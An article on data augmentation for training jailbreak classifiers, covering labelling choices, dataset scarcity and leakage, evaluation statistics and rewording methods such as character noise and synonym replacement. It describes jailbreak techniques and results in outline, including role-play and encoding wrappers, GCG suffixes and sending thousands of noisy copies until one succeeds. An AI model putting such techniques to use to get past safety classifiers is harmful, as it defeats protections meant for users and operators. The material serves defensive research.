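# Data augmentation for training jailbreak classifiers

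## Jailbreak classifiers and their shortage of training data

Developers train large language models to refuse some requests, such as those for help building a weapon or running a fraud. A jailbreak is a prompt or conversation written to make a model answer such a request anyway. Common types include role-play, false claims of authority, encoded text, and translation into a language that the model's safety training barely covered. A jailbreak classifier is a second model that labels prompts or replies as either jailbreak or harmful, or as benign, so that the operator of a service can block the bad ones. To train it, developers need labelled examples of both classes, but real jailbreaks are scarce and soon go out of date. Data augmentation creates new training examples by changing existing ones in ways that should keep their labels correct.

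### Where a classifier sits

An operator can put a classifier before the main model, after it, or both. An input classifier reads the prompt and can stop it before the main model responds. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) used input classifiers in its experiments because they add little delay and let a service stream its answer. An output classifier reads the reply, usually along with the prompt. It can catch harmful content whatever technique produced it, but the service must either hold the answer back or risk the user seeing part of it before the harm is caught. Some detectors draw on the main model's internal activations, which requires access to them.

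A separate classifier is useful even when the main model has safety training because it costs less to retrain, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025). A large model's safety training often lags months behind the newest jailbreaks, whereas an operator can retrain a small classifier every week. This advantage depends on having new training data.

### Request, attempt and success

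Asking outright for instructions for a crime is a harmful request but not a jailbreak. Wrapping the same request in a role-play to get around the model's refusal is an attempted jailbreak, which succeeds only if the model answers with the harmful content. Public datasets often give all three the same positive label.

WildGuardMix, a large public collection of prompts and replies, labels whether each prompt is harmful and includes both plain and adversarial prompts. BeaverTails labels each question and answer as a pair, so the same question can be safe in one row and unsafe in another. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) tests one detection method on both collections, although a positive label means something different in each. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, pooled 18 datasets under a single "malicious" label. That label covers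 harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections (instructions that an attacker hides in material the model processes, such as an email) and attempts to extract hidden system information. *DecipherGuard* (2025) makes a clearer distinction, separating 1,879 unsafe prompts from the 18,790 jailbreaks that its developers made by applying ten techniques to each prompt.

Success is the hardest of these labels to assign because it depends on the target model. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) counts a wrapped prompt as successful if the model refuses the plain request but answers the wrapped one. The number of prompts that met this test ranged from 830 to 1,330, depending on how readily the model refused to begin with. The same prompt can therefore succeed against one model and fail against another, and its label may no longer hold after a developer updates the model.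 The label also depends on the judge. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues checked 40 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful and found that only 3 met their stricter standard of actionable harm.

Input classifiers don't have access to the model's reply, so it is more workable to label prompts by whether they attempt a jailbreak than by whether the jailbreak succeeds. Piet and colleagues require their detector to block every successful jailbreak but allow it to label failed attempts either way. Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), who benchmark 33 safety filters in *BELLS-O*, likewise argue that a filter doesn't need to distinguish working jailbreaks from failed ones and should block anything that could be dangerous.

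The harder case is a harmless request inside a jailbreak wrapper, such as a cooking question with a "no rules" role-play around it. Waibl and colleagues label it benign because they test for harmful intent. On benign prompts of this shape, the median specialised detector raised a false alarm 50.4% of the time, against 14.2% for general-purpose language models prompted to act as filters. One commercial detector, Lakera Guard, caught 95.3% of the jailbreaks but also flagged 81.9% of the benign prompts. Waibl and colleagues conclude that specialised detectors react more to adversarial form than to intent. That seems right, but part of the gap may come from different definitions, since a developer who set out to flag every jailbreak wrapper would count many of those false alarms as correct. Developers have to decide how to label these prompts before augmenting them, because every altered copy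 inherits the label.

### Why examples are scarce

Some safety collections are large. *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation* (2025) takes 77,013 training prompts from WildGuardMix alone. Many others are small. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) lists safety collections of 210, 450 and 939 prompts, and one with 666 jailbreaks. Developers lack a large, varied set of real, correctly labelled jailbreaks.

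Piet and colleagues started with 3,219 prompts marked as jailbreaks in JailbreakHub, which gathers prompts from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing sites. Removing duplicates left 2,674, and keyword filters then removed 1,036 role-plays, each written for a single purpose. A search for telltale phrases found 318 likely jailbreaks, and a manual check confirmed 223 of them. The researchers then read the remaining 1,320 prompts and sorted them into six categories, which included harmful requests with no jailbreak, harmless or borderline prompts, and notes telling the human user how to proceed. They ended with about 900 confirmed jailbreaks, of which only 72 contained a request. The rest were wrappers, jailbreak text with no request, so the researchers had to add harmful requests from elsewhere. Some prompts were lost because the researchers wanted only wrappers that fit any request, which excluded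 single-purpose role-plays even though these can be jailbreaks too. Still, training on the original labels would have taught a classifier that some harmless prompts were attacks.

Collecting new examples is slow too. For *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues recruited 48 participants from a university course to attack a language model for two hours each, then annotated all 1,364 conversations by hand. An earlier version of the paper (2025) keeps only successful attacks and excludes those aimed at the surrounding system, where malicious intent was a matter of opinion. This left 91 records for its detection experiments, and the paper describes the dataset as too small to train a conventional detector. Training data for output classifiers is also scarce. Waibl and colleagues found few datasets with truly harmful replies and note that people have good reason not to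 circulate such text.

Pooling the public collections helps less than their combined size suggests, because they overlap. JailbreakBench, a widely used benchmark, draws on the older AdvBench and on the Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition, according to *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025). *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) analyses one dataset and then tests on prompts from another, but notes that the first dataset's jailbreaks came from the second. *Chain of Risk* (2026) pooled seven public sources and had to remove near-duplicates and lightly modified attack templates so that a few styles would not dominate. Of the 3,900 jailbreaks in Piet and colleagues' own benchmark, 3,000 were made by repeatedly sampling from 76 wrappers and combining them with different requests.

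Pooling datasets can also lead a classifier to learn which dataset a prompt came from instead of whether the prompt is malicious. Of the datasets in Fomin's study, six contain only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so a classifier can do well on the mixture by recognizing the source. The source is easy to recognize. Fomin trained a separate model to identify it, and that model was right 96.6% of the time.

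Most of the training data is in English. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (Jiang, Xu et al., 2026), a paper on multilingual detection, reports that good jailbreak examples are still scarce in low-resource languages (those with little text available for training). Sets of prompts that express the same jailbreak in several languages are even scarcer. *SafetyPrompts* (2024), a review of 144 open safety datasets, had already found a clear lack of both non-English and naturalistic data, along with a trend towards fully synthetic datasets. Cleaning can worsen the imbalance. The filtering step in *Chain of Risk*, for example, deletes every non-English prompt. The data also becomes less useful over time because attackers change their techniques.

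### Training on altered copies

Augmentation starts from a seed example, an original prompt with its label, and applies a transformation to it, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a new wrapper. The altered copy keeps the seed's label. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for its label (1 for jailbreak, 0 for benign) and $T$ for the transformation. The new training example is then $T(x)$ with label $y$. Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that make the classifier's average loss, a measure of its error, as small as possible over the original examples. With augmentation the average also runs over transformations:

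$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{T\sim\mathcal{T}}\left[\,\ell\big(f_\theta(T(x)),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of seed examples, $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of transformations (usually including the one that changes nothing), $f_\theta$ is the classifier and $\ell$ is the loss. The inner average penalises the classifier when an edit from $\mathcal{T}$ makes its prediction worse. If $\mathcal{T}$ contains only spelling errors, training pushes the classifier to ignore them, but doesn't guarantee any benefit against translations.

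Developers approximate the inner average by training on a limited number of copies of each seed. In *Semi-Supervised Learning for Large Language Models Safety and Content Moderation*, several language models each write one altered copy of every example, and the training procedure picks one at random each time the example comes up.

However, the copies are not independent examples. DecipherGuard's 18,790 jailbreaks contain only 1,879 different requests and ten techniques. Copying can also unbalance the classes. Jiang and colleagues began with equal numbers of jailbreaks and benign prompts, translated them into ten further languages, and discarded translations that failed their checks. They ended with 1,239 jailbreaks and 2,232 benign prompts. To compensate, they weighted the loss in inverse proportion to class size, so an error on a jailbreak counted about 1.8 times as much as one on a benign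 prompt.

Augmentation assumes that $T$ preserves the label, meaning that $y^*(T(x)) = y^*(x)$ for every seed $x$ and every transformation in use, where $y^*(x)$ is the prompt's true label. This assumption is safer for some of the three targets than for others. A reworded harmful request is usually still harmful, and a reworded jailbreak is usually still an attempt, but it may no longer work, which would make a "successful" label false. Jiang and colleagues keep a translated jailbreak only if its meaning survives translation back into English and it still draws unsafe output from a model. Developers who skip such checks risk label drift, where a change of meaning makes the inherited label wrong and the classifier trains on the error.

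Data augmentation predates jailbreaks. In 2019 Jason Wei and Kai Zou published a set of four simple edits for text classifiers with little training data: replacing words with synonyms, inserting synonyms, swapping words and deleting them at random. Developers have since used similar edits to train safety classifiers. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a classifier trained on data augmented with character noise, typing errors, letters replaced by look-alike digits, word-level paraphrases and reordered sentences. Peng and colleagues use a language model to write many variants of a few observed jailbreaks, and they cite Wei and Zou as earlier work of the same kind. Their method changes far more of the text than a synonym swap does, so it can add more variety, but it also carries a greater risk that a variant no longer fits its original label.

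### Measuring a classifier

A classifier gives each input a score, and the operator blocks everything that scores above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate, or recall, is the share of jailbreaks that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold never reduces either rate, so neither means much without the other. Tehabsim and colleagues choose the false-positive rate they will accept, then set the threshold at the score that only that share of benign prompts exceeds. If they accept 1% and have 1,000 benign prompts, ten may score above the threshold. A small change in the false-positive rate can accompany a large change in recall. For one detector and one family of attacks, they found that recall rose from 11.4% to 100% as the false-positive rate went from 5.4% to 7.6%.

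This dependence can make augmentation look more effective than it is. A classifier trained on thousands of extra jailbreaks may simply score every input higher, which raises both recall and false alarms if the threshold stays the same. Peng and colleagues guarded against this by resetting their retrained classifier's threshold to keep the refusal rate unchanged.

Attack success rate is the share of jailbreak attempts that obtain harmful content from the whole guarded system, which requires the classifier to let the attempt through and the main model to comply. The rate can fall because either the classifier or the main model improved. A classifier can also miss many attempts without raising the rate if the main model refuses them. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore interpret their recall figures as the share of attack prompts detected and make no claim about harm prevented.

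Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are jailbreaks. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, it depends on how common jailbreaks are. With $\pi$ for the share of jailbreaks in the traffic,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Suppose that a service receives 1,000,000 prompts and that 0.1% of them, or 1,000, are jailbreaks. A classifier with 95% recall catches 950. What else it flags depends on its false-positive rate:

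| False-positive rate | Jailbreaks flagged | Benign prompts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 950 | 9,990 | about 9% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 999 | about 49% |
| 0.01% | 950 | about 100 | about 90% |

If 0.1% of prompts are jailbreaks and a classifier has a false-positive rate of 1%, more than nine in ten of the prompts it flags are harmless. The 0.1% share is an assumption, but a plausible one. Piet and colleagues found 54 jailbreaks, or roughly 0.3%, among nearly 20,000 real prompts from WildChat, a public record of chatbot conversations. That is probably an undercount, because they read only the prompts that had drawn a toxic reply from a test model.

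The same arithmetic applies to augmentation. Suppose extra training data lifts recall in the example from 95% to 99% but also raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. The classifier then catches 40 more jailbreaks and blocks 999 more harmless prompts. The added false positives are hard to notice on a balanced test set. Jiang and colleagues test with 30 jailbreaks and 30 benign prompts in each language, and with equal numbers of each, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of about 99%.

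## Setting aside test data and choosing measures

To find out whether augmentation helps, a developer trains one classifier on the original examples and another on the augmented set, then compares them on prompts left out of both training sets. The developer has to set those prompts aside before making any altered copies. Otherwise, versions of the same seed prompt end up in both the training and test data, a problem called leakage, and a classifier can score well just by memorizing the seed.

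### Copies on both sides of the split

Suppose a developer makes five altered copies of every seed, which gives six versions of each, then shuffles the whole collection and puts 90% of it into training and 10% into the test. Any test prompt has five siblings, and each sibling has about a 10% chance of being in the test too. The prompt has no sibling in training only if all five landed in the test with it:

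$$P(\text{at least one sibling in training}) = 1 - 0.1^{5} = 0.99999$$

A test prompt therefore has a 99.999% chance of having a sibling in the training set. A larger test set hardly helps, since the chance is still about 97% with a 50/50 split.

To keep copies of the same seed from ending up in both the training and test sets, the developer splits the data by seed before augmenting it. The developer gives each seed an identifier that all its copies inherit, then applies transformations to each set separately. A third group of seeds, the validation set, is used to decide which transformations to use, how many copies to make and where to put the threshold. Without a validation set, a developer who tries twenty recipes and keeps the one with the best test score has fitted the classifier to the test set, even if no seed has copies in both training and test.

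Seeds can also be near-copies of one another, because the public collections overlap. *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* (2026), a paper on detecting prompt injections, checks 14 public sources for overlap with other sources of the same class. It counts the prompts in each source that share at least 13 consecutive words with a prompt in another. It also finds each prompt's closest match in the other sources using embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. A paraphrase can easily avoid sharing 13 consecutive words with its original, so the embedding check matters more for augmented data. Both checks can fail to match a translation with its original. For copies that developers make themselves, a recorded identifier is more reliable.

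Most measurements of the damage from leakage come from neighbouring fields. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) found leakage in 57% of the papers it examined on language models and security. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to find security flaws in code and added a growing share of the test set to the training data, from 20% to 100%. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose almost linearly with that share. The effect is probably smaller when the training data contains only variants of the test prompts, because a paraphrase reveals less than the exact test item.

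*Fifty-Two Shades of Pig* (2026) describes a closer parallel in the UCR archive, a standard collection of 128 time-series datasets, 41 of which have test sets that are not independent of their training sets. One dataset, for recognising hand movements, has recordings of the same five people in both sets. A developer can measure the effect in their own data by adapting a design from *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026), which tests classifiers that look for secrets such as passwords. It tests them with all duplicates present, with only near-duplicates left, and on items that have no duplicate. The equivalent for a jailbreak classifier is to report results on a random split next to results on a split by seed.

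Fomin provides the most direct evidence on malicious prompts. He measured AUC, the chance that a random malicious prompt scores higher than a random benign one. A simple classifier reached 0.996 when he split the pooled datasets at random, and 0.997 on the official test sets that six of the datasets provide. When he left out each dataset in turn, trained on the rest and tested on the one left out, the AUC fell to 0.912. For the six datasets with official test sets, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 25.4 percentage points, so using an official test set did not prevent inflated scores. Leakage between siblings does not explain the whole gap, because a left-out dataset also has its own topics, formatting and labelling rules.

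Test data from a separately named collection can still overlap with the training data. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* describes its training and test sets as distinct, but their jailbreaks come from the same source. Only a search for shared or near-identical prompts could establish that the sets are distinct.

### Four harder splits

Splitting by seed stops a classifier from meeting its test prompts in disguise. The test still resembles the training data in other ways, since both sides use the same techniques and languages and date from the same period. Developers can withhold more:

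| Split | What stays out of training | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen requests | Every version of the requests in the test | The classifier hasn't just memorised particular harmful questions |
| Held-out transformations | At least one way of altering prompts | Detection extends to alterations that nobody trained it on |
| Unseen languages | Every prompt in the test language | Detection carries over from the training languages |
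| Later dates | Everything collected after a cut-off | The classifier copes with jailbreaks that appear after training |

Splitting the data by request can leave the same wrapper in both the training and test sets. This is acceptable when testing known wrappers around new requests, but it is leakage when testing new wrappers. To test both cases, a developer can split wrappers and requests separately, then report results for known wrappers with new requests, new wrappers with known requests, and prompts in which both parts are new.

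Testing a classifier on a transformation left out of its training data can expose a weakness that an average over familiar transformations hides. Piet and colleagues tested their detector on AutoDAN and GCG, two kinds of automatically generated attack that were absent from its training data. It flagged 9% of 1,600 AutoDAN prompts and 12% of 1,200 GCG prompts, although it caught more than 99% of the jailbreaks in their main dataset. A classifier trained on paraphrases might fail just as badly on encoded text, and a test made only of paraphrases would not reveal it.

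The model that writes the variants can also cause leakage. In an early run of BELLS-O, a benchmark by Waibl and colleagues, a small Mistral model used as a filter detected about 97% of harmful requests and won by a wide margin. Another Mistral model had written the benchmark's synthetic prompts. After the researchers had a model from outside the tested group paraphrase those 380 prompts, the Mistral filter's score dropped to 94% and no other filter's score changed materially. This is one case with a three-point difference, but it is a good reason to use different models to write the test variants and the training copies.

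BELLS-O includes requests translated into low-resource languages. The median dedicated detector caught 16.6% of the harmful ones, and the median general-purpose model caught 80.2%. The larger version of Meta's Llama Prompt Guard 2, one of the detectors, caught 0.9% of them but 68.9% of prompts that used role-play, authority or similar psychological techniques. Waibl and colleagues did not control what these systems were trained on, so this isn't a strict test of unseen languages. For a strict test, a developer has to remove a language from the training data, including any translated copies.

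Attackers who adapt to a classifier can do better than any fixed test suggests.

### Ten months of jailbreaks in order of date

The split by date comes closest to what happens after a classifier is deployed. Piet and colleagues built their benchmark, JailbreaksOverTime, for this purpose, using prompts dated February to December 2023. The 76 wrappers they sampled repeatedly come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted and voted on jailbreaks. The researchers used 188 archived copies of the site to estimate each wrapper's votes on every day of the period.

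They then drew ten jailbreaks for each day. For half of the draws, on average, a wrapper's chance of selection depended on its total votes, to imitate novices who pick something well known. For the rest, it depended on how fast its votes were rising, to imitate experienced users who follow the latest trend. They completed the set with dated jailbreaks from JailbreakHub and benign prompts from WildChat. The set therefore contains real wrappers at simulated frequencies.

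A detector trained on the first month and never updated missed steadily more jailbreaks over the next nine months. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. These figures may understate the decay. Popular wrappers stay in the simulated traffic, so many later test prompts probably repeat wrappers from the training month. Using only wrappers that first appeared after the training cut-off would be a harder test.

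The researchers compared this fixed detector with two that they retrained every week. One trained on all the prompts seen so far, with their correct labels. The other trained on its own predictions. Each week, the current version labelled the new prompts, and the researchers added them to the training set with those labels and trained the next version on the enlarged set. They ran each arrangement ten times.

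| Training | Recall at 1% false positives | Recall at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| First month only | 98.0% | 95.8% |
| Weekly, correct labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Weekly, the detector's own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

After the first month, human labels added no measurable benefit. The method worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough that the previous week's detector could recognise most of the new ones.

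Self-labelling and augmentation both enlarge a training set without new human labels. Augmentation adds $T(x)$ with its seed's label $y$, while self-labelling adds $x'$, a real user prompt, with the label $f_\theta(x')$ that the current classifier predicts. Real prompts can bring in wording that no developer would have thought to generate, but self-labelling risks training the classifier on its own mistakes. If it catches only 12% of a new attack, as with the GCG prompts, the other 88% enter next week's training set as benign examples. The labels on augmented copies don't depend on the classifier's current ability, but the copies help only if the chosen transformations resemble what attackers later do.

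Self-labelling also needs enough human-labelled data to start from. With one week of it instead of a month, recall at a 0.3% false-positive rate was 97.3%, against 99.8% with correct labels throughout. When the researchers also retrained monthly instead of weekly, recall fell to 95.6%, almost the same as the 95.5% of a detector they never updated. They didn't test whether augmenting the first week's examples would make up for the missing three weeks, but that would be an obvious next experiment.

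Piet and colleagues propose a separate monitor for attacks that the detector can't recognise. When a prompt draws a harmful reply, the monitor replaces the original request with ten known harmful ones and counts how many types of harm appear in the replies. It found 40% of the AutoDAN prompts and 59% of the GCG prompts, with a false-positive rate of 1% on the main dataset. Analysts could add the prompts it finds to the training set and use them as new seeds for augmentation.

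### 6,406 test prompts from 720 requests

Augmentation can enlarge a test set as well as a training set. Waibl and colleagues ran 620 harmful and 100 benign requests through nine generation slots each. Eight slots each apply a single technique, such as encoding or translation. The ninth rotates among five psychological techniques, because having a language model invent a scenario for each prompt costs more. This would have produced $720 \times 9 = 6{,}480$ prompts, but 74 translations failed the quality check even after five attempts, leaving 6,406 prompts (5,507 harmful and 899 benign).

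Because the benign requests go through the same techniques, the benchmark can show whether a filter responds to the request or to its wrapper. The researchers ran 19 systems on it, five of them dedicated detectors and 14 general-purpose models. The table gives the median for each group on some of the techniques:

| Technique | Dedicated: harmful flagged | Dedicated: benign flagged | General-purpose: harmful flagged | General-purpose: benign flagged |
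|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 54.7% | 43.0% | 91.4% | 2.1% |
| Request inside structured data | 89.4% | 82.0% | 96.2% | 43.5% |
| Text drawn as ASCII art | 43.1% | 44.0% | 10.1% | 0.5% |
| Psychological techniques | 70.5% | 70.0% | 85.9% | 16.8% |
| Request among harmless questions | 6.5% | 5.0% | 89.4% | 1.0% |

The dedicated detectors flag harmful and harmless prompts at similar rates in nearly every row. On psychological techniques, the median rates are 70.5% for harmful prompts and 70.0% for harmless ones, so these detectors as a group barely distinguish between harmful and harmless requests in the same kind of wrapper. If the test had contained only harmful prompts, 70.5% would have looked like moderate success. A developer who wants to block every jailbreak wrapper would read the table differently but still have to explain the last row, where the dedicated detectors flag almost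 nothing.

BELLS-O also shows how hard it is to rank filters when one catches more jailbreaks but also flags more benign prompts. GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 on both measures across four jailbreak datasets, catching 90.5% of jailbreaks against 76.6% and flagging 15.9% of benign prompts against 25.6%. Two versions of Mistral's Ministral are harder to rank. The 14-billion-parameter version flagged far fewer benign prompts than the 3-billion version, 9.7% against 29.3%, but it also caught fewer jailbreaks, 68.3% against 74.4%. The larger model may be better at telling jailbreaks from benign prompts, or it may just have a higher threshold for flagging. General-purpose models give a yes-or-no verdict in this benchmark, so there is no score that could be used to compare them at the same false-positive rate.

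Even the definition of a flag can change the measured false-positive rate. The researchers count a reply as flagged when a provider's own safety system stops it. Under that rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a false-positive rate of 14.4%, which falls to 3.5% when those cases are left out.

### Making the comparison fair

A classifier that outputs scores allows a cleaner comparison. The developer gives each classifier its own threshold, $t_{\text{base}}$ or $t_{\text{aug}}$, so that both have the same false-positive rate $\alpha$ on the benign validation prompts. The gain from augmentation is then the difference in recall on the test:

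$$\Delta_\alpha = \text{TPR}_{\text{aug}}(t_{\text{aug}}) - \text{TPR}_{\text{base}}(t_{\text{base}})$$

Using one threshold for both classifiers would bring back the problem of an augmented classifier that simply scores everything higher. The developer should also report the false-positive rate that each threshold produces on the test data, since it won't be exactly $\alpha$. A summary such as the AUC can't replace this comparison, because it averages over every threshold, including many that would block far too much ordinary traffic. Two classifiers with the same AUC can have quite different recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

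The rate also depends on which benign prompts the developer uses. GPT-5.2 flagged 7.8% of the benign prompts in the main BELLS-O jailbreak set but 32.4% of those from WildJailbreak, a public collection. It makes sense to set the threshold using prompts that resemble real traffic and to report results on difficult benign prompts separately.

The classifiers trained with and without augmentation should start from the same seed prompts, so that differences in the original data aren't mistaken for an effect of augmentation. They should also get the same amount of training. With five copies per seed, the augmented set is six times as large, so one pass over it updates the classifier six times as often. A suitable control repeats each original six times and keeps the same balance of jailbreaks and benign prompts. If the augmented classifier still does better, the variety in the copies helped, not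 just the extra training. Where developers can collect more real examples, another control can replace the copies with an equal number of new prompts to measure how much a copy helps compared with a new prompt.

Training involves chance, such as in the order of the examples, so one run of each classifier isn't enough. Over ten runs, Piet and colleagues report 98.0% recall, plus or minus 2 points, for the fixed detector at a 1% false-positive rate. The margin for the retrained detectors was at most 0.04 points. A single lucky run of the fixed detector could have hidden the benefit of retraining. They ran their other experiments only once, which makes some of the smaller differences hard to interpret. For example, recall was 97.8% when they retrained on the half of the data where the detector was least confident, and the difference from the fixed detector's 98.0% could easily be noise.

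### How much a small test can show

Even a perfect result on a small test leaves room for a poor classifier. Suppose that a classifier flags none of 330 benign prompts, which is what 30 in each of 11 languages would come to in a multilingual test like that of Jiang and colleagues. If its true false-positive rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false positive in $n$ independent prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The largest rate that would still produce such a clean result 5% of the time is

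$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/330} \approx 0.9\%$$

For larger tests, $3/n$ is a good approximation of the limit. A rate of 0.9% would mean about 9,000 false alarms in a million benign prompts, even though the test found none. For a single language with 30 benign prompts, the limit is 9.5%. Waibl and colleagues likewise note that finding no false positives in their 300 plain benign requests is still consistent with a rate of up to 1.3%. Their figure is a little higher than the formula's because they use a two-sided interval.

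To support a claimed false positive rate of 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 benign prompts with no false positives. Comparing classifiers at that rate requires far more. JailbreaksOverTime has 19,650 benign prompts, so a 0.1% rate corresponds to only about 20 false positives, and the threshold depends on those few prompts.

Recall is also imprecise when the test set contains few jailbreaks. Catching 27 of 30 gives a recall of 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 97%. Anthropic used 5,681 held-out attempts to test its Constitutional Classifiers. With a test that large, the margin would be under one percentage point either way if every attempt were independent.

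Altered copies of one request are not independent, though, and adding more of them to a test gives less information than their number suggests. Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of an estimate. For clusters of $m$ prompts with correlation $\rho$ between results in the same cluster, it is roughly

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

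The main BELLS-O set has about nine versions of each request and a median design effect of 1.8, so its 5,507 harmful prompts carry about as much information as 3,060 independent ones. A second set in the benchmark applies hundreds of combinations of techniques to only ten harmful requests. Its design effect is about 53, so its 8,233 harmful prompts carry about as much information as 155 independent ones. The 95% interval for GPT-5.2's recall is wider on that set (90.1% to 99.6%) than on 2,000 WildJailbreak prompts (98.0% to 99.1%). All 836 benign prompts in the second set wrap the same sentence, and the researchers give no interval for false positives on that set.

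When two classifiers take the same test, a paired comparison makes better use of the data. McNemar's test ignores the prompts on which they agree and looks only at the disagreements. If $b$ is the number of jailbreaks that only the first classifier catches and $c$ the number that only the second catches, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

BELLS-O compared ten pairs of filters, so it divided the usual 5% significance level by ten. A developer who tries several augmentation recipes needs a similar correction. On plain harmful requests, the leading filter averaged 94.9%, and two rivals each averaged 92.9%. The leader won 34 disagreements with one rival and lost 12, a significant difference. It won 46 disagreements with the other and lost 25, but this difference was not significant because that rival's errors overlapped less with the leader's. For the jailbreak sets,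 BELLS-O also adjusted the test for prompts that share a request, and two of the ten differences that had looked significant no longer did.

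## Paraphrasing and other rewriting in the same language

The simplest way to create more prompts from a seed set is to reword the seeds in the same language. The four main methods range from altering a few letters to rewriting the whole sentence. The table shows how each might change a harmless question about a frozen program. A crude classifier could mistake this question for a harmful one because it contains the word "kill".

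| Method | Possible result |
|---|---|
| None (original) | How do I kill a process that is hanging on my computer? |
| Character noise | How do I kil1 a proecss that is hnaging on my computer? |
| Synonym replacement | How do I murder a procedure that is dangling on my computer? |
| Back-translation through Spanish | How do I end a process that is stuck on my computer? |
| Paraphrase by a language model | One of my programs has frozen. How can I force it to close? |

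### Character noise

Character noise imitates careless typing and simple disguises. A program picks characters or words at random, then swaps letters, changes capitals or inserts look-alike digits. The main settings are the share of the text to alter and the number of copies. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, put typing errors in 8% of eligible words and leave file names, dates and amounts alone so that the request stays the same. At that rate, the example above would get about one error. Much heavier noise makes a prompt unreadable. If the developer adds noise only to jailbreaks, the classifier may learn to treat typing errors as a sign of a jailbreak.

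Attackers also make many noisy copies of a harmful request and send them until one works. *Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) describes a replication of this attack that used 5,000 copies of each of 159 harmful prompts, made by scrambling words, changing capitals and altering characters. The researchers sent all 795,000 copies to a small Llama model, and an automated grader counted 26,946 successes, or 3.4%. If a developer labelled every copy "successful jailbreak", about 97% of the labels would be wrong, whereas "attempted jailbreak" would be correct for all of them. The attempts are still worth catching, because if each copy had a 3.4% chance of success, an attacker who sent 100 would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

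Kim, Derakhshan and Harris (2024), in *Robust Safety Classifier Against Jailbreaking Attacks*, tried an early form of noise augmentation that adds noise to the end of a prompt and leaves its original words unchanged. They wanted to stop GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request. Generating one GCG string took 61 to 102 seconds on average, depending on the target model, so they appended 20 randomly chosen strings instead, which took less than 0.1 seconds. They made seven noisy copies of each AdvBench prompt and one of each example from their other collections, and named the result Bot Adversarial Noisy Dialogue. They then trained a small classifier, Adversarial Prompt Shield, with and without these copies.

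Trained without the noisy copies, the classifier had an average F1 score of 73.9 on ordinary test examples and 60.4 on examples with random strings appended. Trained with them, it scored 73.5 and 73.4. Augmentation thus removed almost all the damage from noise and lowered the score on clean text by 0.4 points, a difference that could be chance because each figure comes from a single training run. However, the researchers produced the test noise in the same way as the training noise, so these results don't show whether the classifier can handle other alterations.

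They also don't report a false-positive rate, and F1 is a poor substitute for one. AdvBench shows why. All 520 of its prompts are harmful, so a classifier can't raise a false alarm on it, and precision is always 100%. F1 then depends only on recall, $R$:

$$F_1 = \frac{2R}{1+R}$$

On AdvBench, the unaugmented classifier scored 92.2 without noise and 42.6 with noise, which correspond to recall of about 86% and 27%. The augmented classifier scored 100 with and without noise, but a classifier that flagged every input would also score 100.

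The test against real GCG strings is more informative, because this version of the classifier had trained only on random strings. On three language models, the classifier cut the attack success rate from 25.0%, 44.9% and 35.6% to between 1.3% and 1.9%. Two older classifiers barely reduced it. Kim and colleagues left their own unaugmented classifier out of this comparison. It might have blocked many of the same requests, especially since AdvBench supplied prompts for both training and testing. The noisy copies probably helped, given the earlier F1 results, but the study doesn't show by how much.

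### Synonym replacement

In synonym replacement, a program replaces some of the words in a prompt with words of similar meaning from a thesaurus or a language model. The developer decides what share of words to replace, which words to leave unchanged and how many copies to make. *LJ-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of questions about crime, replaced 30 common words with synonyms to enlarge its collection.

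The typical fault is choosing a synonym for the wrong sense of a word. In the example, "murder a procedure" is nonsense to a human reader, and the classifier has to learn that it's benign. Replacing words can also stop a jailbreak from working, because it may depend on its exact wording.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) provides some evidence of this. Its system first compares each prompt with a store of known jailbreaks. To test whether rewording could get around that comparison, the researchers replaced words in 1,440 jailbreaks with synonyms for up to 20 rounds, stopping when a prompt no longer resembled anything in the store. The share of prompts that succeeded against the whole guarded system fell from 4.9% to 1.4%.

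Part of this fall came from a second check on the input, which let through 3.3% of the reworded prompts and 6.9% of the originals. The reworded prompts that passed also worked less often on the main model, about 42% of the time compared with 71% for the originals. The researchers suggest that the replacements may have removed cues that the jailbreaks relied on. A classifier trained to flag attempts can still learn from the weakened copies, but too many would fill its training set with wording that attackers have little reason to use.

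### Back-translation as rewording

Back-translation translates a prompt into another language, called the pivot, and then back into English. The sentence is rebuilt twice, so word order and phrasing can change along with the vocabulary. The reworded English prompt is then used as training data. The main setting is the choice of pivot, and using several pivots produces several versions of each seed prompt.

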